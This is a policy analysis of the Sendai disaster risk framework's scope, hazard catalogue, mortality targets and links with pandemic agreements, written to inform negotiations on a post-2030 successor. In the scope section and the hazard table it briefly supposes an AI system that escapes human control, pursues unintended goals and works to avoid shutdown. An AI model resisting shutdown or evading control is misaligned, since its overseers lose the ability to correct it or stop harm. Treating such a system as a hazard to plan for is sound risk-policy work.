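UNISDR's *Chart of the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015-2030* reproduces the paragraph that sets the framework's scope (UNISDR was renamed UNDRR in 2019). The framework applies to disasters of any size, frequent or rare, sudden or building up over years, caused by "natural or manmade hazards" as well as "related environmental, technological and biological hazards ...". The paragraph's second sentence extends the framework to managing disaster risk in development, at all levels and in all sectors.

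"Large-scale" has no upper limit. In 2017 the General Assembly endorsed a definition of disaster as a serious disruption of a community or society "at any scale", so a famine on five continents qualifies. "Infrequent" fits an eruption that occurs every few centuries. It fits slightly less well for an event that has never happened, but governments are unlikely to have wanted to cover rare disasters and exclude unprecedented ones.

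"Manmade" covers both accidents and attacks, so it includes a virus that a technician carries home from a laboratory by mistake and one that someone releases on purpose. "Biological" covers the virus whether or not anyone has altered it. The scope of "technological" is less clear. The examples in the 2017 definitions include nuclear radiation, dam failures and factory explosions, which are mostly industrial accidents.

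A strict reader might argue that "related" means technological hazards count only when they are connected to another hazard, as the Fukushima accident was to the tsunami. This makes little practical difference, because "manmade" comes earlier in the sentence and covers most technology. A reluctant government has a better argument in the phrase "in development", which suggests housing, farms and power grids. A defence ministry could reply that missiles are none of these.

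| Catastrophic risk | Wording that reaches it | What remains doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Large eruption or asteroid impact | Natural, large-scale, infrequent | Very little |
| Natural pandemic | Natural, biological | Very little |
| Engineered pandemic | Manmade, biological | Whether disaster planners or security services should prepare for a deliberate release |
| Extreme climate change | Slow-onset, environmental | Whether the framework covers warming itself or only the storms, droughts and heat it worsens |
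| Failure of an AI system that runs a power grid | Manmade, technological | Very little |
| AI system that escapes human control | Manmade, perhaps technological | What the hazardous event is, and when it begins |
| Nuclear war | Manmade, and environmental for the famine that follows | Whether armed conflict belongs in the framework, since governments left it out of the text |

The two AI cases differ. If faulty software blacks out a region for two weeks, officials face an ordinary technological disaster with an unusual cause. An AI system that pursues goals nobody intended, and works to avoid being shut down, might do no visible harm until it was too late to stop. Disaster officials are used to hazards that occur at a specific place and time. A government could argue either way about whether Sendai covers such a system, so new wording on scope could change the most for AI.

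### What governments have added about AI

The UN General Assembly adopts a resolution on disaster risk reduction every December. *Disaster risk reduction* (2024), resolution 79/205, repeats Sendai's scope almost word for word, with "human-made" in place of "manmade". Governments repeated the scope again in resolution 80/137 of December 2025. The Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, submitted that text along with many other drafts.

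In paragraph 29 of UN General Assembly resolution 80/137, governments ask for better understanding of the risks from rapidly changing systems, "including advancements in artificial intelligence". The phrase seems to have entered the yearly resolutions in December 2023. It appears in paragraph 24 of resolution 78/152 (official Russian text, *Снижение риска бедствий*) and, a year later, in paragraph 26 of resolution 79/205.

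The idea is a few months older. In March 2023, diplomats preparing for the midterm review circulated a first draft of the UN General Assembly's *Political declaration of the Midterm Review of the Sendai Framework* (2023). One sentence covered the need to understand new risks, including the "adverse impacts of rapid technological change and artificial intelligence". The drafters noted a source beside most sentences, very often the Assembly's resolution of December 2022, but they marked this one "New language", so the 2022 resolution probably had nothing similar. In the next paragraph, they also recommended investing in AI as a tool for assessing risk.

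Governments included AI in a disaster resolution three years running, which suggests they thought its risks had some bearing on disaster policy. That is a useful precedent for anyone who wants the successor to cover AI.

The phrase commits governments to very little, however. In the 2024 text, it comes at the end of a long paragraph about training, data and technology transfer for developing countries. Governments stress the need to understand the risks but don't require anyone to reduce or report on them, so a ministry could satisfy the request by holding a seminar. They are much more specific about climate change. Four paragraphs earlier, they urge states to carry out disaster risk assessments that consider climate projections, which a ministry can do by including future rainfall in its flood maps.

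### Why the catalogue matters more than the clause

In 2019 UNDRR and the International Science Council set up a working group to identify all the hazards relevant to Sendai, according to the University of Geneva's *UNDRR/ISC Hazard Information Profiles Updated*. The group's catalogue, the Hazard Information Profiles, came out in 2021 and sorts 302 hazards into eight types: hydrological and meteorological, extraterrestrial, geological, environmental, chemical, biological, technological, and societal. Each profile gives a standard definition of the hazard and describes what drives it and what harm it does.

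The scope paragraph allows an official writing a national risk assessment to consider almost any hazard, but gives little guidance on where to start. With the catalogue, the official can cross out the hazards that cannot affect the country, look up the definitions of the others and send each one to the agency that knows most about it. A hazard missing from the catalogue will not be on the official's list, and probably no agency will be assigned to it.

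The *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* (2025), published by UNDRR's information service PreventionWeb, describes how governments can build the profiles into their disaster strategies, loss databases, official statistics, regulations and investment decisions. The profiles are also available as a machine-readable dataset. This makes comparisons between countries easier, but a hazard without an entry could disappear from the records. If an AI system caused a blackout and the catalogue had no entry for AI, a clerk would record only a power failure, and researchers who later searched the database would not find the cause.

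The publishers intend these uses, but a count of the ministries that start from the catalogue would be better evidence of its influence. The catalogue profiles both heatwaves and pandemics, but it doesn't rank hazards or estimate their probabilities. A ministry with four staff therefore has to decide for itself which to study first.

People who want governments to consider a neglected hazard could get it into the catalogue much more easily than into the scope clause. UNDRR and the Science Council maintain the catalogue with help from outside experts, and they can add a hazard without waiting for 193 governments to agree on wording.

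### What changed in the 2025 revision

The two organisations began a revision in 2023. It involved 330 authors and reviewers from more than 150 organisations and produced a list of 281 hazards, according to UNDRR's *Hazard definition and classification review* (2025). UNDRR's June 2025 announcement, *From heatwaves to cyber threats* (2025), gave the number as 282. A preliminary version of the full text, UNDRR and International Science Council's *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025), carried a notice that corrections were pending, which may explain the difference.

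After additions, removals and mergers, the new list has 21 fewer hazards than the old one, but it doesn't necessarily cover less. UNDRR's *Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs)* (2025) explains that the revisers regrouped the profiles and wrote "chapeau" profiles, which give general information about a family of similar hazards. The one on toxic gases, for example, also applies to gases that have no profile of their own. Some hazards that no longer have their own profile probably remain under a broader heading.

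The revisers also added sections to the profiles on how to monitor the hazard and how it interacts with other hazards. The interaction section has a diagram of cascades, which the International Science Council's *UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles 2025 update* (2025) describes as incomplete, and the text adds detail where information exists. This brings the catalogue closer to the way global catastrophes would unfold. For example, a planner who followed the cascade from a volcanic eruption might consider failed harvests overseas as well as ash on roofs.

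UNDRR's summary of the main updates mentions neither AI nor engineered pathogens. That is weak evidence that the catalogue omits them, because the summary doesn't name any individual hazard the revisers added. The June announcement includes cyberattacks and pandemics among its examples of hazards in the catalogue.

An engineered pathogen fits fairly easily under pandemics, and the 2023 survey of hazards that could escalate already treated it that way. AI has no obvious place. The 2021 catalogue did not include it, and the eight hazard types have stayed the same. A profile on cyberattacks would cover a criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's network, but not an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people running it.

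Adding AI later should at least be simple, because the new numbering system leaves room for more hazards within each cluster. The first two editions came out four years apart. If UNDRR and the Science Council keep to that interval, the next will appear in 2029, shortly before the successor takes effect.

### Three drafts and an engineered pandemic

Suppose that in 2034 a researcher alters an influenza virus so that it spreads more easily between people, and the virus escapes from the laboratory. By the time doctors identify it, travellers have carried it to three continents. How well a mid-sized country copes will depend partly on what its disaster ministry did beforehand. Negotiators could try to influence that in several ways.

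The successor could keep Sendai's wording, which already covers a human-made virus because it includes both biological and human-made hazards. A disaster ministry may well have an influenza plan that it wrote with health officials, and much of that plan would still work, since hospitals need beds and masks wherever a virus comes from. But the planners would be less likely to have considered a virus that existing vaccines don't stop, or an outbreak in which the police want to treat the first laboratory as a crime scene.

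Leaving the paragraph unchanged also protects it, because governments that reopen a text can remove words as well as add them. Reopening it would give a delegation that dislikes "manmade" or "biological" its best opportunity since 2015 to remove the word. The drawback is that broad wording by itself seems to change little. Biological hazards were within Sendai's scope for nearly five years before COVID-19, and most countries were still badly prepared for it.

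Negotiators could instead add a clause on global catastrophic risk, which might apply the framework to "disasters that could cause catastrophic loss of life worldwide, whatever their cause". Because the clause would define disasters by their outcome, it would cover pathogens that nobody has thought of yet and remove most of the doubt about whether the framework covers AI. An official who wanted to spend three months studying a worst-case pandemic could cite the clause if a superior objected. The clause would also build on resolution 79/205, in which governments recognised that hazards can trigger one another with effects at the global level.

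Defining the risk would be difficult. Under a threshold of 10% of humanity, the clause would exclude a pandemic that killed 2%, or about 165 million people. Planners also can't know in advance how many people a virus will kill. Covering any hazard that "could" reach the threshold avoids this second problem but would include almost every new strain of influenza. The clause would also lead negotiators to argue about weapons and AI in talks that might otherwise stay on floods and droughts.

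A wider scope wouldn't give the ministry anything specific to do, either. Negotiators could do that by adapting the Assembly's sentence on climate projections to urge states to carry out risk assessments that consider plausible worst cases, including engineered pandemics. This request would probably achieve more than a scope clause, and negotiators could include it without changing the scope paragraph.

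A revisable annex would be more concrete still. The successor would keep its general scope and attach a short list of priority hazards for every country to assess, which governments would review every few years. If engineered pandemics were on the list, each country would have to assess them or leave a visible gap in its report. Governments could also add hazards as technology changes. Few would have listed AI in 2015, but by 2023 they were mentioning it in their yearly resolution.

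Agreeing on the annex's list of hazards would be difficult because countries would press for the ones that hurt them most, and ten entries could easily become sixty. An expert poll wouldn't settle the matter, given the odd results of the 2023 survey. Ministries might also neglect any hazard the annex omitted, including the next unexpected threat.

The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this problem by combining a general rule with lists. It bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, listed or not, and has schedules of chemicals that countries must declare and open to inspection. Member states first added chemicals to the schedules in November 2019, 22 years after the convention took effect and 20 months after attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. The comparison is loose because the convention is binding and Sendai is not, but it suggests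 that an annex will change slowly if governments must agree on every entry.

UNDRR and the International Science Council revised their whole catalogue of hazard profiles in about two years. Negotiators could therefore leave the scope paragraph as it is, ask states to assess their worst cases, and let the two organisations mark the profiles of hazards that could escalate into a global catastrophe. A national ministry would then have a request to act on and a profile to start from. But its government could ignore the marks more easily than an annex it had agreed to, because it would not have negotiated them.

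## Targets and indicators for catastrophes that may never occur

Even if governments agree to assess their worst cases, Sendai's present targets would be little help in judging by 2040 whether the world has become safer. The best known target measures deaths, and a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity will most likely not happen in any particular decade, whether or not governments prepare for it.

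### How the targets are calculated

Under Target A, governments aim for a lower average death rate in 2020–2030 than in 2005–2015. The rate for a single year is:

(deaths + missing persons) ÷ population × 100,000

According to McClean, writing for UNDRR, 82 countries with a total population of 4 billion reported 22,000 people dead and 1,900 missing for 2018, or about 0.6 per 100,000 people. UNDRR compares ten-year averages of such figures, in practice using 2005–2014 as the baseline.

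Under UNISDR's technical note *Indicator 13.1.1* (2018), a death counts only if it happened during the disaster or directly afterwards, as a direct result of the hazardous event. A drowning in a flood would count. It is much less clear whether to count a child who dies of malnutrition a year after an eruption on another continent, yet hunger would probably cause most of the deaths in a nuclear winter.

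Governments left the choice of indicators to a working group of experts they had nominated. The group met in Geneva three times between September 2015 and November 2016. The United Nations' *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (2016) lists its 38 indicators. The General Assembly endorsed them in February 2017, and the first reporting cycle began in January 2018, according to UNDRR's *Technical guidance for monitoring and reporting on progress*.

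The 22 indicators for Targets A to D measure outcomes, meaning losses that occurred, such as deaths, wrecked homes, ruined crops and closed clinics. The other 16, for Targets E to G, mostly measure capacity, meaning the plans, systems or resources in place. One of the 16, the share of at-risk people protected by evacuation after a warning, is closer to an outcome.

The experts decided that every country must be able to use every global indicator. They rejected some measures that already had internationally recognised methods because a significant number of countries did not collect the data. Almost any indicator of catastrophic risk would conflict with this rule. But countries can add their own national targets and indicators, according to PreventionWeb's *Sendai Framework Monitor*. A few governments could therefore try out a new measure before anyone proposes it for all countries.

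Governments report on themselves. An official in each country collects figures from the ministries and submits them, and UNDRR's *Better data. Stronger decisions. Resilient communities* describes the results as "country-owned" and validated by governments. Countries may use their own methods and decide which buildings count as critical infrastructure.

The resulting figures change from report to report, even for years long past. In 2021, UNDRR put the death rate for 2005–2014 at 1.98 per 100,000. The UN Secretary-General put it at 1.62 in 2024, and the current figure is 2.12. Yearly averages can also be confused with totals. UNDRR gives 92,947 damaged or destroyed infrastructure units for 2016–2025 on one page of its website and 929,470 on another. The smaller number must be a yearly average, since the Secretary-General reported 94,428 units a year in 2024, and he also described the 1.6 million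 service disruptions as a yearly figure.

Some organizations lack the data to measure progress toward their disaster targets. The Pan American Health Organization aimed to cut disaster mortality in the Americas by at least 10% between 2019 and 2025, but its *Mortality rate due to disasters per 100 000 population* lists progress as "Not enough data".

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening in any year and would kill 10% of the world's 8.2 billion people.

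- The death toll would be 820 million.
- The expected toll is 0.1% of that, or 820,000 deaths a year.
- As a rate, this is 10 per 100,000 people a year.

The latest recorded rate for all disasters is 0.75 per 100,000, so this one danger would carry about 13 times the weight of everything governments now count under Target A. (The comparison is slightly rough. UNDRR's yearly toll of 37,900 and its rate of 0.75 imply a population of about 5 billion, so the rate seems to cover only the countries that report.)

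If governments halved the danger to 0.05% a year, perhaps through safer laboratories and fewer weapons on high alert, they would save an average of 410,000 lives a year, nearly eleven times the recorded toll of disasters. Yet this would almost certainly not change the results for Target A. The chance of getting through ten years without the event would rise from 99.0% (0.999¹⁰) to 99.5%, so in about 199 decades out of 200, the death figures would be the same whether or not governments had acted.

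Neglect would be just as hard to detect. If governments let the annual probability of a global catastrophe rise tenfold, to 1%, they would still have about a 90% chance of a decade without one, and could cite falling flood deaths as proof of progress.

If the event occurred, it would kill 10,000 people per 100,000 in one year. Averaged over the decade, that is 1,000 per 100,000 a year, more than 1,300 times the latest rate. The problem would show up in Target A only then, when few governments would be able to report the data.

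Waiting longer for data hardly helps. Over a thousand years, the chance of no event is 37% at the original risk and 61% at half that risk, so even a millennium without an event would be weak evidence that the policy had worked.

COVID-19 is a real example of the same difficulty. Its official death toll, averaged over ten years, is about 9 per 100,000 people worldwide a year, enough to turn the reported fall in disaster mortality under Target A into a steep rise. UNDRR and the World Health Organization (WHO) wrote a working paper on how countries should report these deaths through the Sendai system, but the headline rate still excludes them.

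There is a decent statistical reason to exclude outliers. UNISDR advised countries to report losses event by event so that analysts could include or exclude catastrophic outliers when they looked for trends. An analyst assessing whether flood warnings work, for example, should exclude losses from a pandemic. But a headline rate that always excludes outliers will never include a global catastrophe. The remedy is to publish the rate both with and without outliers.

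### Estimating the risk instead of counting losses

UNDRR is also working on forward-looking measures, according to its *UN endorses Global Framework to strengthen disaster-related statistics* (2026). One is average annual loss, which a modeller calculates by multiplying the loss from each possible event by its yearly probability and adding up the results. In the worked example, this is the 820,000 deaths a year, and it halves as soon as the danger halves, even if no catastrophe has occurred.

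A risk score calculated from a disaster's probability depends on how that probability is estimated. Modellers can use decades of river levels to estimate the probability of floods, but for an engineered pandemic they would have to ask experts, and a government could improve its score by choosing more optimistic ones.

Another measure is probable maximum loss, the loss that a country would exceed only once in some long period. The result depends heavily on the period chosen. European insurers must hold enough capital for a loss expected once in 200 years. A 200-year period would leave out the imagined catastrophe, which is expected once in 1,000 years, while a 2,000-year period would give a loss of 820 million deaths. Both results are correct, so a ministry could choose the period that suited its budget.

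Estimates like these are useful for deciding what to work on, but they would make poor targets for individual governments, which need something they can count and others can check.

### Counting preparations

The easiest option is to extend Target E. Governments could count the countries whose disaster strategies include a plan for at least one global catastrophe, with each ministry reporting whether it had such a plan. Every country could use this indicator, and it could improve from year to year even if no disaster occurred.

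It would also be very easy to satisfy. A government could have a consultant write a chapter on nuclear winter in two weeks, and the chapter would count even if nobody in the food ministry read it. Many countries already use UNDRR's criteria to score the quality of their own strategies, according to the UN Statistics Division, but governments have a reason to score themselves generously.

The International Health Regulations, the main global agreement on the spread of disease, are the closest precedent. Each year governments score themselves from 1 to 5 in areas such as laboratories, disease surveillance and border posts. These scores help a health minister see which part of the system is weakest, but they do not reliably predict what will happen in a crisis.

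The Global Health Security Index, which outside researchers compile, ranked the United States first and Britain second in 2019, but both then lost a great many people to COVID-19. Ledesma and colleagues found in 2023 that higher scores were associated with fewer excess deaths after adjusting for age and unreported deaths, although the United States was a notable exception. Capacity therefore matters, but a score may not reflect whether leaders will use it.

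Physical reserves are harder to fake than plans. A government could report how many days it could supply its people with food or essential medicines without imports. Members of the International Energy Agency already report their oil stocks this way, and must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. Switzerland requires companies to store three to four months' supply of staples such as grain, rice and sugar.

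A country of 20 million people would need about 12,000 tonnes of grain a day, or 0.6 kilograms per person, to provide the usual emergency ration of 2,100 calories. Ninety days would take about 1.1 million tonnes. A statistician could report the same grain as 135 days' supply by assuming a ration of 1,400 calories, or raise the figure further by counting animal feed. Countries could also count grain they have a contractual right to buy abroad, as some do with oil, but in a global famine that right might be worth very little.

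Stocks also decay, and in 2020 some American states received expired masks from the national stockpile. An indicator that measures stocks in days of supply would therefore need a standard ration, a rule against counting foreign stocks and occasional inspections of the contents.

A nuclear winter could ruin harvests for years. Ninety days of stored food would not last that long, but it would give countries time to ration food, slaughter livestock that eat grain and switch to other crops. If rich countries all filled their silos at once, they would raise the price of bread in poor ones, so a target would have to allow for slow purchases and shared regional stores.

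Under Target G, governments already report how many people per 100,000 are covered by early warning information, and what share of local governments have a plan to act on it. The average score for coverage was 0.54 out of 1 in October 2025, according to UNDRR. A ministry can inflate its figure by counting everyone within range of a phone mast. It would be better to send a test message, then ask a random sample of people whether they received it and knew what to do.

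For pandemics, speed may matter more than coverage. Some health agencies use a "7-1-7" target, which means detecting an outbreak within seven days, notifying the authorities within one day and completing the first steps of a response within seven more. This measure is useful because countries can collect the data during ordinary outbreaks of measles or cholera, and so practise the skills they would need in a rare catastrophe. However, an official can claim that an outbreak began later than it did. A country's speed against measles would also be a poor guide to how it would handle an AI system that had escaped human control.

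### Testing preparations

A stress test goes further by requiring officials to show how they would use their plans and reserves. Each country would work through the same scenario, such as a year in which the world grain trade halves or a month without grid power. Ministries and the companies that run infrastructure would report how long they could keep supplying food and water and running hospitals, and which gaps they found.

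European countries did something like this after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Nuclear operators examined how their plants would cope with earthquakes, floods and the loss of power and cooling. National regulators reviewed these assessments, and teams from other countries then reviewed the regulators' reports.

A stress test can be run without knowing how likely its scenario is, which is a great advantage for catastrophes that have never happened. Its usefulness does depend on how severe the scenario is. In July 2010, Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed a European test of whether banks could survive a downturn. By November, Ireland needed an international bailout, largely because of its banks.

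A government that designs its own test will be tempted to make it easy, so outsiders should choose the scenario. It might also be wiser for countries to report how many of the gaps from the last test they have closed, rather than whether they passed. An official who finds a problem would then have something to gain by admitting it. Countries could keep the details secret, since a public list of weak points in the power grid could help attackers.

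Outside experts can also check a country's whole assessment of its risks. Since 2016, more than 100 countries have invited international teams to review their ability to handle disease outbreaks through WHO's Joint External Evaluations. A country first scores itself, then discusses the scores with the team, and the agreed results become public.

Reviewers may be lenient out of politeness, especially if their own country will be reviewed next. Governments also choose what to show them, and would probably keep anything about nuclear war or biological attacks classified. Publishing the country's first self-score beside the final score would at least show how much the visit changed it.

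Cost is the larger obstacle, because reviewing all 193 UN members once every five years would take about 39 visits a year. A successor framework might begin with countries that volunteer, or with a lighter exchange in which neighbouring countries read each other's assessments.

All these measures require disaster agencies to get information from other ministries, and the Secretary-General's 2024 report described such data as a continuing challenge. Agencies can collect it one sector at a time. *Technical guidance notes on Sendai Framework reporting by ministries of health*, by WHO and Public Health England, explains what health ministries should supply for each target. Agriculture and energy ministries would need similar guidance before anyone could trust a figure for days of food or power.

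### Indicators that no single state owns

Some of the most relevant indicators are global, such as the number of nuclear warheads, the size of grain stocks, the number of laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens, and the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. Scientific bodies and UN agencies could publish these without waiting for 193 governments to report.

The search for asteroids is the best precedent for measuring progress against a catastrophe without waiting for one to occur. In 1998 NASA set out to find at least 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, the size that could cause a global catastrophe, and by 2011 astronomers had done so. They could estimate how many remained by checking how often their surveys picked up asteroids already on the list.

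Most other catastrophic risks are harder to track than asteroids, which no one can conceal and whose numbers don't rise when a government changes policy. The number of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but the chance of a war also depends on alert levels, disputes and luck. States can conceal warheads and laboratories, and whoever compiles a global index can change the result by changing what goes into it.

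All countries also share responsibility for a global indicator, so no individual minister is held accountable when it worsens. It would work best alongside national targets, as a check on whether countries' plans together reduce the risk.

### The 2024 proposal for goals after 2030

*Beyond 2030: structures for achieving sustainable development* (Cernev and Fenner, 2024, *Frontiers in Climate*) contains the most developed published proposal for tracking risk alongside the next development goals. The proposal would replace the present 17 goals with seven, on planetary boundaries, growth within resource limits, basic services, poverty and hunger, inequality, health and education, and institutions. The new goals would run from 2030 to 2050, with reviews in 2035, 2040 and 2045.

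At each review, the UN would also assess what might happen if countries missed their targets. It would report whether each risk had grown or shrunk over the past five years and suggest corrections. If a country fell behind on clean water, for instance, the UN would trace how this could cause illness and lost work, which would slow growth and leave less money for the other goals.

Cernev and Fenner borrow an idea from the climate diplomat Simon Sharpe, who wants risk assessors to begin with the outcome people most need to avoid. Assessors would identify a plausible worst case for each goal and place, then estimate how likely it is. For example, they might estimate the probability that heat will exceed what a human body can tolerate, or that crops will fail badly enough to cause famine deaths.

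This would deal with the main fault of Target A, because reports could show a risk rising before anyone dies of it. But it would cover only part of the problem, since a country could meet every target on water and schools while one of its laboratories made influenza more contagious. Cernev and Fenner suggest that a separate framework should accompany the goals, possibly an updated Sendai Framework that recognises global catastrophic risk and includes measures to reduce it, but they don't work out how to measure that risk.

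Two other features are poorly suited to catastrophes. The targets assume steady progress from one five-year period to the next, which is reasonable for installing water taps but not for an event that either happens or doesn't. The article also suggests that bodies such as the World Trade Organization could reward success and punish failure with economic sanctions. The threat of sanctions over a bad risk score would give governments a strong incentive to report a good one, whether or not they had reduced the risk.

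The proposal comes from an opinion article, and nobody has tested it. Cernev also wrote the 2022 Cambridge paper arguing for the inclusion of catastrophic risk in the next Sendai Framework, so the two publications are more one line of argument than independent support for each other.

### What the 2026 statistics framework can measure

In March 2026 the UN Statistical Commission endorsed the Global Disaster-Related Statistics Framework, a common set of definitions and tables for disaster data. Six UN regional and global bodies and UNDRR began the work after a request in 2019. The text they submitted to the commission, the Inter-Agency Expert Group on Disaster-related Statistics' *The Global Disaster-Related Statistics Framework (G-DRSF)* (2026), covers the risk before a disaster, the harm it does and the money spent on reducing risk. The framework adds no global indicators or reporting duties,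 according to UNDRR's *FAQs on the Global Disaster-Related Statistics Framework (G-DRSF)*, and countries decide how much of it to use.

Its tables on coping capacity are the most promising part for global catastrophes. They have fields for trained emergency staff, households with an emergency plan, people covered by social protection, and homes with backup food, water and electricity. These figures can change even in a year without disasters. After the Canterbury earthquakes in New Zealand, for example, surveys found that households had become much better prepared, partly by storing food and water.

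Statisticians can also record losses that involve no physical damage. The expert group gives the example of COVID-19, which closed schools for months without damaging the buildings. Recording such losses would make the effects of a pandemic or a cyberattack clearer in the economic figures than counting only wrecked buildings would.

The framework is much weaker on the features that make a catastrophe global:

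- **Exposure.** Statisticians lay a map of people and property over a map of the hazard. This works for floods in the Indonesian city of Pontianak. For a new pathogen the hazard area is the whole planet, and nobody has reliable probabilities to put on the map.
- **Borders.** Each country counts the events inside its own territory. If an eruption in one country ruined harvests in 50 others, statisticians would have one eruption and up to 50 food crises to connect, using notes that countries add where possible.
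- **Time.** The impact tables leave out long-term consequences such as deeper poverty and shorter lives. They would miss much of the harm if a society took generations to recover.
- **Spending.** The accounts include only money whose main purpose is disaster risk reduction. A vaccine factory or a grain reserve that a government built for other reasons might not count, although the group plans more research on such cases.

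The expert group chose these limits for good reasons. Statisticians need to attribute losses to particular events, and they lack agreed methods for many long-term effects. The framework could therefore supply some data for a target on household reserves or warning coverage, but not an estimate of global catastrophic risk. Countries have also only begun to apply it. According to PreventionWeb's *Sixth Global Expert Forum for Producers and Users of Disaster-related Statistics*, experts planned to use a September 2026 meeting in Geneva to discuss how to put it into practice. Most governments will probably have only a few years of comparable figures when the successor begins.

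### Candidate targets

A good target would work for every country, show progress without a catastrophe, and be hard for officials to fake. None of the candidates does well on all three criteria. A target that asks countries for a worst-case assessment is the easiest to agree on but also the easiest to fake. Audited reserves and common stress tests give better evidence but cost more. It would make sense to ask every country for an assessment first, and let volunteer countries try reserve audits and stress tests before these become global indicators.

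Rows marked "constructed" in the table are illustrations, not existing proposals. Their numbers are starting points, and no research shows that 90 days or 90% is the right level.

| Candidate target | Sign of progress | Main weakness | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish Target A with and without catastrophic outliers | Both rates fall | Very rare events still seldom appear | Constructed from UNISDR's advice on outliers |
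| Include a plausible global worst case in every national strategy | More countries publish an assessment, and outsiders review it | A government can write one and ignore it | Constructed as an addition to Target E |
| Assess every five years whether major risks are growing | Estimated risk falls | The estimates depend on expert judgement | Cernev and Fenner, whose version covers the risks of missing development goals |
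| Store enough food for 90 days without imports | Inspectors confirm more days of supply | Poor importers may need help to pay for it | Constructed on the model of oil reserves |
| Run a common stress test every five years | Countries close more of the gaps they found last time | A mild scenario would make everyone look ready | Constructed on the model of Europe's nuclear tests |
| Reach 90% of people with a test warning | More people in a random sample received and understood it | A warning is little use to people who cannot act on it | Constructed from Target G |

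## Links to health, security and technology bodies

Other institutions already work on most global catastrophic risks, and some have legal powers that UNDRR lacks. Disaster agencies don't license laboratories, inspect weapons sites or test AI models. A successor to the Sendai Framework would therefore have to connect its national plans to what the other institutions do, or cover what they leave out.

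### From a mention to a common trigger

Institutions can connect their work loosely or closely. The table runs from the weakest kind of link to the strongest.

| Link | What it involves | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-reference | One agreement mentions another | Sendai asks health and disaster officials to help carry out the International Health Regulations |
| Shared data | One body sends its measurements to another | Stations built to detect nuclear tests also send data to tsunami warning centres |
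| Joint indicator | Countries report the same figure under two agreements | Disaster deaths count towards both Sendai and the Sustainable Development Goals |
| Joint secretariat work | Staff from several bodies plan together | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and other organisations keep a joint plan for radiation emergencies |
| Common trigger | Bodies agree in advance on the signal that starts a response | A 1% chance of impact sets off an international asteroid warning |

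A cross-reference takes almost no effort to add, but governments can easily ignore it. A common trigger is far more useful in an emergency because nobody has to argue about whether to begin, but governments must first agree on what to measure and who makes the announcement. Weak links can also become stronger. For example, two ministries that already share data on hospital beds could later agree to start a joint response when a certain number of wards are full.

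### The Bangkok Principles, ten years on

Health has the longest history of such links. In March 2016, a year after governments adopted the Sendai Framework, Thailand hosted a conference on its health aspects. More than 300 representatives from 54 governments and other organisations attended, according to IISD. They called on countries to plan for epidemics alongside earthquakes, floods and storms.

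The conference adopted the *Bangkok Principles for the implementation of the health aspects* (2016), a list of seven recommended measures for governments. These include covering health in disaster plans and disasters in health plans, giving health officials seats on disaster committees, making hospitals safer, training health workers, cooperating across borders and making laws consistent. The fifth measure is for governments to include disease in national risk assessments and warning systems, and to record illness and injury in their databases of disaster losses.

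The text has no deadlines, budgets or numerical targets, and it describes the measures as ones that "could assist countries", so it is almost impossible to say that a country has failed to comply.

Some action did follow. WHO published a global framework for managing the health risks of disasters in 2019 and set up a research network on the subject. UNDRR's *Helping the ‘Bangkok Principles’ take root in Thailand* describes how the host country began applying the principles, with a webinar that more than 200 officials attended. A webinar is a modest result, but officials who have met before a crisis tend to work together better during one.

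Governments had not acted on many of the recommendations when COVID-19 arrived, less than four years after the conference. If countries had fully adopted the fifth measure, UNDRR's headline figures for deaths would probably include the pandemic.

Nobody seems to have counted how many governments changed their plans because of the principles, so there may have been improvements that went unrecorded. On the available evidence, the principles helped to create a professional community and much guidance, but did little to change how ministries divide their work. A similar list for AI or food security would probably have the same result unless governments also reported something countable, such as whether the health ministry sits on the national disaster committee and when the two last rehearsed an epidemic together.

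### The health regulations and the Pandemic Agreement

The International Health Regulations bind 197 parties and already cover the first days of almost any pandemic. A government must notify WHO within 24 hours of finding that an outbreak may be an international emergency, and it must share what it knows whatever the outbreak's origin, including a laboratory. The regulations also link WHO to the IAEA, which WHO must notify immediately of any health event within that agency's field.

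Governments amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. WHO's Director-General can now declare a "pandemic emergency", the highest level of alert. It applies when a communicable disease is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting society or trade, or is at high risk of doing so. The response must also require whole governments, not only health ministries. Each country must name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations, which gives its disaster ministry a point of contact.

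This declaration could serve as a common trigger. The successor to Sendai might ask every disaster ministry to check food stocks, power supply and transport within a few days of a pandemic emergency, without waiting for shortages. The trigger would work less well in the eleven states that rejected the 2024 amendments. Seven of them, including Germany and Brazil, said they needed parliamentary approval first. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to have objected on political grounds, mostly over sovereignty.

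Governments adopted a second instrument, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, on 20 May 2025. It deals more with prevention and with fair access to medical products. Each party would have to plan for prevention and surveillance across several sectors, and these plans would cover laboratory safety and security (WHO, 2025). Parties would also cooperate to protect transport workers and seafarers and let them cross borders. Phrases such as "subject to the availability of resources" soften many of the duties.

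The WHO Pandemic Agreement is not yet in force, and countries cannot sign it until governments adopt an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. The annex would set out how countries share dangerous pathogens and what they receive in return. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reports that negotiators have failed to agree on it since July 2025. African countries want a share of the resulting vaccines to have the same weight as access to pathogens. Under their proposal, samples and data would stay with countries or regions, and manufacturers that wanted to use them would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO.

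Negotiators were supposed to submit the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing to the World Health Assembly in May 2026. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), they now aim for May 2027. Sixty ratifications must follow before the agreement takes effect, so it may still not be in force when governments negotiate the disaster framework. Disaster negotiators would be wise to avoid requesting pathogen data, because that would bring the same dispute into their own talks. Data on hospital generators or medicine stocks should be much easier to share.

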